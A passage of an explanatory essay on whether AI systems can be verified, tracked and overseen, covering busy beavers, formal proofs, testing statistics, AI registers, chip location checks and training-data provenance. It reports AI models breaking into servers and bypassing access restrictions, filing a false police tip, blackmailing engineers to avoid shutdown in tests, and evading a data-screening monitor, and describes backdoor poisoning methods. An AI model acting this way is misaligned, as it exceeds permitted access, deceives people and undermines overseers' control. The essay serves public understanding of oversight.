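Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. These are very small programs for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A program's size is its number of states, which are roughly its lines of instructions. The busy beaver number for a given size is the largest number of steps taken by any program of that size that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. No single procedure can calculate this number for every size, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Anyone who knew the number could run a program of that size for that many steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would.

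In 2016 the fifth busy beaver number was still unknown. The longest-running five-state program known to halt took 47,176,870 steps, but Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 others seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. These programs were far simpler than everyday AI software, so Alfonseca and colleagues used them to suggest how hard it would be to inspect a superintelligence.

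In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, a mostly amateur online collaboration, proved that no five-state program that eventually stops runs for longer than the record holder. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state programs. The group wrote methods that each dealt with a whole family of them, then worked through the few remaining programs by hand. One program settles into a repeating pattern only after more than a trillion trillion steps, so nobody could have discovered the pattern just by running it. The group wrote the whole proof in a form that a computer could check.

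This does not contradict Turing. He showed that no one method works for all sizes, and mathematicians got past size five by inventing new methods. The 2021 version of the paper similarly says that a solution exists for any given size but must grow more complex without limit as the size increases. At some size, human mathematics can no longer settle every case. In 2016 the programmer Stefan O'Rear built a 748-state program that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, the program runs forever, and by Gödel's theorem those axioms can't prove that it does.

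Whether a harmless-looking program is safe can also depend on an unsolved mathematical problem. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is nearly three centuries old, is that no such number exists. People have checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one, but until somebody proves the conjecture, nobody can certify that the program is safe.

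Now suppose that the program instead tests the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number satisfies a certain inequality. A program could test one number after another and open the safe if any failed. At the start of November 2026 nobody could have shown that this program was safe. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Anyone could then prove that the same program would never open the safe.

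### Why checking is easier than finding

Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to finish it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day.

Lean can do this because each line of a formal proof must follow from earlier lines or from the axioms by one of a fixed set of rules, which leaves nothing to judgement. A computer can check each line without a plan of the whole argument, and checking twice as many lines takes roughly twice as long. Finding a proof is harder because the lines have to be chosen. With ten plausible choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ ways to write just 20 steps, though checking any one of them takes only 20 tests. If the statement has no proof, an exhaustive search never ends, and nobody watching it can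 tell whether it will eventually succeed. Mathematicians and AI systems find proofs because they have a good sense of which choices to try.

A gatekeeper can therefore leave the work of proving a program safe to whoever wants to run it. The applicant, human or machine, submits the program with a proof that it is safe, and the gatekeeper runs a small, trusted checker on the proof. It does not matter whether the applicant is honest or cleverer than the gatekeeper, because the checker will reject a false proof. People still have to make sure that the checker works and that the theorem means what they think it means. The second task was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on its definitions.

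### Building programs so that people can check them

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can judge an arbitrary AI, but argue that nobody has to build an arbitrary one. Designers can start from components proved to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many different systems with that property.

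An ordinary neural network is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and similar steps, so it always finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a judge, a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. If both the network and the judge always finish, no rejected output can get through.

Loops can keep an AI system from ever halting. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint, notes that a language model keeps producing text until it happens to produce an end marker, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent puts the model inside another loop, in which it acts, checks the result and acts again, and that loop may never end either. The preprint proposes a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. It acknowledges that halting only makes questions about the system decidable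 and does not make the system good.

Because real computers are finite, whether a program is safe can be decided in principle, but the check can take too long to be possible in practice. Pérez-Acle adapts Turing's argument to programs with a time limit. A hostile program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts before time runs out. Any checker that is always right must therefore spend about as long on that program as the limit allows, which is no faster than running the program in isolation and observing it. If memory is the only limit, a program with *m* bits of memory can have up to 2*ᵐ* states, and checking the hardest programs takes about that many steps. Even if the whole Earth were a computer, it could not list all the states of 310 switches.

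But that impossibility again applies to checkers that never make a mistake and never abstain. Pérez-Acle ran tests on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction comes from hostile programs and is not typical of programs in general. He also shows that a gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every program, provided a checkable list includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse.

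Engineers have built large, useful programs this way, using what is called formal verification. In 2009 an Australian team announced a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as specified. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof had about 200,000. The work took around 20 person-years. DARPA, the American defence research agency, later had seL4 installed on an unmanned helicopter. Hired attackers who already controlled one part of the onboard computer could not break into the parts that flew the helicopter.

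Alfonseca and colleagues object that such methods suit train scheduling but not a superintelligence, which people would want to use on epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right about usefulness, since a machine that people can check may be less capable than one they can't, and somebody else may build one that can't be checked. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a related argument that anyone who gets hold of a proven-safe AI can remove its safeguards and spread the altered copy. Designers can choose which programs to run, but there are many designers and they don't all make the same choices.

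### Whether learning changes the picture

Landry thinks this kind of reply fails for any machine that learns. He argues that no program can predict in a useful amount of time, even approximately, whether an arbitrary program has a given property. He counts a learning machine as arbitrary because nobody can predict what it will learn. The theorem would then apply to every superintelligence, however carefully its makers built the first version.

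The word "approximately" goes beyond Rice's theorem, which rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that, for one standard type of Turing machine, a simple method solves the halting problem for nearly all programs. This shows that an undecidable question can have a method that almost always works. It is little reassurance about AI, though, because nearly all of those programs are meaningless and soon run off the end of the tape.

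Some of a machine's behaviour also stays predictable as it learns, because it is constrained by a fixed part that learning cannot alter. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how likely a picture is to show a cat. If its last step is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the output stays in that range whatever the network learns. Likewise, a fixed £50 limit on an agent's refunds holds whatever the agent learns.

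Landry's point is stronger for a machine that can rewrite every part of itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers Melo and colleagues. He accepts that people can check a fixed, finite system, but proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

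His proof, like Turing's, is about a method that works for every self-modifying system. A designer could instead forbid any change that does not come with a proof that the new version keeps the property. The machine would then miss some safe improvements that nobody could prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair, but a machine could give up much of its generality and still be extremely useful. Most language models today keep the same parameters between releases, so developers have a fixed set of parameters to examine for each release. But an agent that keeps notes can still change its behaviour between releases, and competition may leave developers little time for the examination.

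### What a proof would have to say

Some researchers want to go further and prove that powerful AI systems are safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whom Melo and colleagues set out to support, argued in 2023 that this is the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a design with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification in that model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme with a similar approach.

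The results so far cover narrow properties. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. They proved, for instance, that when another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, the network would advise a strong right turn. Each network had about 13,000 parameters, and leading language models have millions of times as many. Nobody has published a proof that one of those models will never cause harm.

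By late 2026 AI had made proofs much easier to write, as the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis show. This could make it practical to formally verify far more software. But it helps less with the other two parts of Dalrymple's design, because somebody still has to write a definition of harm and a model of the world in which to look for it.

"Do no harm" does not translate into ranges of numbers the way "Turn right when an aircraft approaches from the left" does. Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Their judge also checks only the output, but the harm may come later. For example, an email with a recipe is harmless to most people but may kill someone with an allergy.

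Suppose a laboratory wants proof that its DNA-making machine will never produce anything that could start an epidemic. Engineers could prove that the machine refuses every sequence on a list of dangerous ones. To prove that the list is complete, they would need to know exactly what every possible sequence does in cells, bodies and populations. If Wolfram is right about irreducible processes, there may be no shortcut to that knowledge.

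Even a correct proof covers only what its model of the system includes. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that used tiny differences in timing to extract secrets from most modern processors. Software proofs that assumed a perfect processor were still valid, but the software could leak secrets anyway.

### How small a risk testing can show

Where no proof is available, people can try to show that a risk is small. Suppose a program fails with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is

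(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a program fails each test independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester therefore needs about three million tests without a failure.

Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, so aircraft makers also rely on analysis of the design. Testers can copy software, though, and a million copies could complete the three billion hours in about four months.

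The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the tasks the program will perform in use, and that the program behaves the same way during tests as it does in use. Testers cannot easily sample situations that have never occurred, and a program that can detect testing may pass all three million tests and then behave differently afterwards.

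## Whether every robot and AI system can be found and tracked

Even if nobody can prove in advance that a system is safe, people can watch it while it runs, but only if they know it exists. Premise 5 is that nobody can observe all the systems. Taken literally, this is true and will probably stay true, because anyone can run a copied model on a private computer without telling anybody. The most powerful new systems are easier to find because they need thousands of scarce chips in large buildings.

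### What tracking takes

Most countries track cars fairly well. They keep a register of cars, and number plates distinguish cars of the same make. Toll gates and cameras record where some cars have been, and the police can look up an owner's name and address in the register. Tracking AI systems would require the same things: an inventory, an identity for each system, a record of its actions and a way to reach whoever is responsible for it.

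A robot can carry a number plate because it has one body, but a single AI model can run as many separate copies. If one of a thousand copies of an agent empties a bank account, the bank can't tell from the model's name who gave that copy its task. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues therefore proposed identifiers for individual agents, along with logs of what they do.

According to Chin and colleagues, the sensors in a control loop may distort what they measure, give too coarse a picture, report too late or stop working. Registers can fail in similar ways, by containing false entries, listing a company but not its agents, or including a system only after it has done harm.

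### Drones with number plates

Governments have done more to track drones than other robots or AI systems. In the United States, owners must register nearly every drone that weighs more than 250 grams. Since 2023, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also required most of these drones to broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which gives an identifying number and the positions of the drone and its operator. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to the owner's name.

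In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this last step was weak. The local police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was working on a way for police to look up drone owners but had no timetable for releasing it, so an officer who spotted a drone with Remote ID might still have no quick way to reach the person responsible.

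Remote ID also depends on owners complying, because a drone with no working transmitter sends no signal. In late 2024 people in and around New Jersey reported more than 5,000 sightings of mysterious drones, which gave the FBI about 100 leads. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. A Remote ID signal could confirm that a light was a registered drone, but a light with no signal could be an illegal drone, an aeroplane, a helicopter or a star.

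### Official registers of AI

The European Union's AI Act requires a database of high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in eight listed fields such as hiring, education and policing. Providers must enter their contact details, the system's purpose, a short account of how it works and whether it is still on the market. The public cannot see the entries for policing, migration and border control, and systems that help run critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Each entry describes a product, so a hiring program that 5,000 private firms use may appear only once. Most AI systems fall outside the eight fields and need no entry.

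The database will also fill up later than planned. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation gave providers of these systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, to comply with their main duties. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. The EU did not postpone a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and Mills says this duty took effect in August 2026.

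China started earlier. Since 2022, companies have had ten working days from a service's launch to file details of any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A year later, the government began requiring a security assessment and filing for public services that generate text or images and could have the same influence. The regulator had listed 346 of these generative services by the end of March 2025. However, the generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public.

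Even governments have trouble listing their own systems. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office checked the AI inventories of 20 US federal agencies and found that five were comprehensive and 15 had gaps or errors. These agencies had a legal duty to report and little reason to hide anything, so a register that relied on reluctant or anonymous operators would presumably be less reliable.

### Agents that pass for people

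The most careful public inventory of AI agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used or commercially important products that can do many kinds of task with little supervision. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent. They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 about safety. They found no evidence of outside testing for 23 of the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the record, but only four sent substantive comments.

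Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had found much the same pattern a year earlier in *The AI Agent Index*, with plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their risks. The two indexes used different criteria, so comparing them cannot show whether documentation improved. A company with missing documents may still have tested in private, but an outsider cannot tell whether it did.

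The index lists products, not running agents, and it omits agents that companies built only for their own use. Staufer and colleagues also examined whether people could recognise the 30 agents online. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI. Seven publish stable technical details that let a website recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and one company advertises that its product browses "like a human".

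Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites. It signs each request with a secret key, and any website can check the signature with a matching public key that OpenAI publishes. Nobody without the secret key can forge the signature. The signature proves which product sent the request, but not which customer was behind it or whether the request is harmless. Websites also can't use signatures to tell unsigned agents from human visitors, who don't sign either. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, began work on standards for how agents identify themselves, but these will help only with operators who adopt them.

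Records of what agents do are also incomplete. Ten of the 30 products give users a detailed log of the agent's actions. Twelve either give users no way to monitor use or only notify them when they reach a limit. It may also be unclear who is responsible for an agent. For example, businesses use templates to build their own agents with HubSpot's Breeze. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot cannot foresee every use of such an agent, and the business cannot inspect the model inside it.

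### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall or switch off every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted a link that let anyone download them. In 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, but users who had copies put them back online.

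AI model files are easy to hide. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. DeepSeek's R1, a large open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, it would take up about 336 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

An inspector with access to a computer can look for exact copies of a model by calculating a fingerprint, a short string of characters that depends on every bit of a file. But changing a single parameter produces a completely different fingerprint. People often change parameters for innocent reasons, such as rounding them so that the model fits on a laptop or training it further on legal documents. The same methods can remove a model's safeguards. More elaborate fingerprints can identify a model even after some of these changes, but the inspector still needs access to the computer.

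Undeclared use inside organisations is probably more common than deliberate hiding. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work and presented its output as their own. Even an honest employer can't report AI use to a register if it doesn't know about it.

### One developer's view of its own systems

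A developer that runs its own models on its own computers and keeps the logs should have about as good a view of an AI system as anyone can get, yet Anthropic took a long time to notice some of what its models did in 2026.

On 18 July Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form stating that it might have information about one of the cases. The tip ended up in the site's records as spam and nobody forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

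Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described other cases. In these, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had done minimal harm. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check that judgement.

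Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during several cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July and soon found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set it should have included. Staff found the missing set in August while preparing files for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and, with Claude's help, examined the 9.2 million matches. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

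Nobody looked at the transcript of the January break-in for about seven months. Keeping a system under observation therefore requires someone or something to read the record of its actions in time. A late reading may be enough if people can undo the harm, but seven months is far too long if they can't. Anthropic could at least reconstruct what had happened from the transcript, which would be impossible for a copy that kept no logs.

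These cases are evidence that owning an AI system is not enough to keep track of it. Anthropic owned the models and had the logs, but for months it did not know that a test environment was open to the internet. Faster automated monitoring might have shortened that delay. The cases are weaker evidence about how well Anthropic monitors its paying customers, because the cybersecurity tests ran without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse.

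### Looking for the chips instead

Advanced AI needs specialised chips and large amounts of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that can print the finest patterns on chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The largest data centres draw as much power as a city, and Epoch AI, a research group, tracks their construction using satellite images and building permits.

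Leading models also come from few suppliers. Three companies dominate the business market for them, and Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If an agent uses one of these models on the supplier's servers, every step of its work passes through those servers. The agent may look like a person to a website, but the supplier can log what it does and cut off its operator. For such agents, tracking a few suppliers can replace tracking each copy.

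Governments have so far tried harder to keep track of chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because it combines the schemes that investigators have uncovered with a guess about the rest.

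Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and two colleagues compared ways to check where an exported chip is. They ruled out satellite positioning, video inspections and several other methods, mainly because these were not secure enough. Physical inspections and a method based on signal delays both passed. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal-delay method did.

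The method sends a signal from a trusted server to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or 150 kilometres there and back. If *t* is the time in milliseconds between signal and reply, then

distance from server to chip ≤ 150 × *t* kilometres

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem further away. To make it seem closer, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have another device in Singapore answer for it, so the method depends on how well that key is protected.

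Companies disagree publicly about whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also found that location checks seem feasible and fairly cheap with software alone, and that they would work better alongside a central register of chips.

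The details could still weaken the law. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would accept "periodic" inspections as one of several alternatives. If inspections are predictable, an operator can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. In November 2026 legislators were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

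### What a chip's location leaves out

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore may be doing routine work for an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power abroad without importing chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them from avoiding export restrictions this way, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the restrictions.

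According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in or owned from China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of a performance measure, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, which score about 15,800 each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the chips over linked buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

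To comply, data centres have to find out who their large customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing power each one uses. This would help anyone trying to monitor advanced AI, because it links the chips to someone accountable for them. But the rule covers only customers linked to certain countries, and a licence does not show what a customer's programs are doing. The United States wrote the rule to compete with China, not to monitor AI in general. The rule also formally abolished an export category for model parameters that the government had created in January 2025.

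Smaller models can escape all of this. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that small models are becoming more valuable for specific jobs, and that better algorithms and a growing grey market have already made chips a weaker point of control. It concludes that people will get round any single point of control. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one high-end gaming card could run open-weight models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier on standard tests. Epoch AI warned that such tests can overstate how good small models are, so the real lag may be longer.

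A threshold of 760 H100s does not cover a single gaming card in somebody's home. If models become dangerous at some level of ability, monitoring large data centres can therefore show who is likely to reach that level first, and may give everyone else some months to learn what such a model can do and prepare for it. After that, people may be able to run a comparable model at home without any inspector knowing.

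## Whether the data that AI systems use can be tracked

Premise 5 covers data as well as machines. Finding every data centre would not show an inspector what data the models there had learned from, or what their agents were reading. The premise is true if observing data means having people read all of it, because there is far too much. But a computer can search trillions of words in seconds if the owner of the data allows it, and some safeguards work on data that nobody has read. Recognising which data will do harm is harder than searching it.

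### How much data there is

AI systems depend on training data, which a model learns from, and on working data, which a finished system reads while running, such as documents, websites and sensor readings. They also produce data, and later models learn from some of it.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes all the training data for its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and each averages about three quarters of an English word, so the data comes to about 3.5 trillion words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 29 million words, so reading it all would take about 120,000 working years. If 120,000 people divided the work, they could finish in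 a year, but each would know only about 27,000 of the documents.

The volume of working data is larger still. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for other companies' software and Google's direct customers, up from 7 billion a year earlier. At that rate, they process as many tokens as OLMo's training set contains in about two and a half hours. About 100 million people would have to read day and night to keep up. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* reports that Gemini 4 Neon alone processed that many in less than three weeks after its launch. Such totals include both what the models read and what they write.

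Cameras produce even more data. An ordinary high-definition camera records 30 frames a second, each with about 2 million pixels at 3 bytes per pixel. That comes to 16 terabytes a day before compression, nearly as much as all of OLMo's training text. But most frames are almost identical to the one before, so a robot can discard nearly all of this data without losing anything that matters.

Nobody has a good count of the AI-made data that other models learn from. Some developers label it. Nemotron-CC, a training set that Nvidia released in 2024, has 6.3 trillion tokens, and language models wrote 1.9 trillion of them. Most AI-made text on the open web has no label. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles online, but the firm relied on detection software, which makes mistakes.

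### Sampling and searching

A developer can learn a lot about a dataset from a random sample, just as pollsters can learn about a population without interviewing everyone. With a sample of 10,000 documents, the developer can estimate what share of the dataset is in English, or about medicine, to within about one percentage point, almost regardless of the dataset's size.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare documents. If 250 of OLMo's 3.2 billion documents were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would have less than one chance in a thousand of including any of them. A 95% chance of including at least one would require a sample of about 38 million, and someone would still have to recognise the harmful document.

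A search can find rare things if somebody knows what to look for. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to show users of OLMo where the wording of an answer also occurs in the training data. A program first sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The computer can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, as in Ashby's search for a single atom. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion tokens.

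When the language model OLMo answers a question, OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps those least likely to be common phrases, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open a web page that contained the same words. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the passages and their documents took about 4.5 seconds per answer on a single server with no AI chips. The answers averaged 458 tokens.

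Liu and colleagues warn that such a match does not show that the document caused the answer, or that the answer is true. OLMo may have learned about the Space Needle from a page that worded it differently, and a false sentence repeated on many websites will produce many matches. Exact matching can also miss a source when the text has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but it no longer ranked the true source first when snippets had more than 15 tokens.

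Other methods try to estimate which training examples caused an output. *TRAK* (2023) tested one on facts that a language model had learned from a set of short texts. Deleting the examples that the method selected damaged the model's recall of a fact more than deleting the texts that stated the fact. A model's recall of a fact can therefore depend more on other examples than on the texts that state it, which is a reason to want such methods. However, Liu and colleagues consider an older family of these methods impractical for trillions of tokens because they require far too much computation.

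Sometimes no single document is responsible for an AI model's behavior. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work to correct this behavior in Claude. Anthropic now thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival, according to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. A search could find thousands of such stories without showing that any one of them affected the model. Anthropic's best remedy was to also train the model on stories in which an AI behaves ethically.

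Tracking training data requires access to it. Ai2 gives everyone access to its data, but the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini keep most of theirs secret, so outsiders cannot sample or search it.

### Records of origin

A provenance record shows where data came from, who made it, what the licence allows and what people have changed since. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced the history of 1,858 widely used text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of them, and the licences they did list were wrong more than half the time. The experts could often establish the correct licence, so the origins were traceable. But the work required specialists, and Hugging Face alone now hosts over 500,000 public datasets.

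An audit can also come too late. Since 2022, developers had been training image generators on LAION-5B, a set of more than 5 billion links to captioned images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared its images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material and confirmed more than a thousand matches. This method avoids the need to look through billions of pictures, but it finds only images that investigators have seen before. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and later released a cleaned version, but by then people had already downloaded models trained on the original.

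The European Union and California now require developers to disclose some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In the official template, developers list their main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

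California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources of the datasets, when the developers collected them and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings may therefore find only the name of a dataset and a range of dates.

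Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to block the law. A federal judge refused to block it while the case continues, and xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November 2026 to reverse that decision. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November. California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

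Even with perfect compliance, a list of the biggest websites in a training set would do little for safety. The list is useful to publishers who want to be paid, but someone could corrupt a model with a few pages on a website too small to be listed.

### When harmful data looks harmless

Poisoning means planting examples in training data to change what a model learns. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it.

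*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish, and 100 documents were too few to plant it. The study trained 72 models from scratch, and the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data. Researchers had assumed that a poisoner needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, so bigger datasets would be safer because the poisoner would have to plant more. In the largest models' data, a 0.1% share would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

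Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. However, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the backdoor made an existing model comply with harmful requests. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. In a different kind of attack, described in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, success depended on the share of poisoned examples in the data rather than their number. Larger models may not be more resistant, since *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of bad data.

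Developers screen training data with automated monitors, which can process far more than people can read, but a monitor's approval does not prove that the data are safe. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. They told Claude to write data that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developers' intentions. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker normally could not do. Screening is only one of several defences, and Anthropic can use the successful examples to improve it.

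Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a problem that better screening of individual documents might not solve. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers from a model that had been told to speak German. The lists contained no German, and a small model trained only on them still answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the 5,000 poisoned ones, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never otherwise. In another experiment, with a harmful trait, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 16%, again only with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with ordinary examples lets a model connect the behaviour to the trigger.

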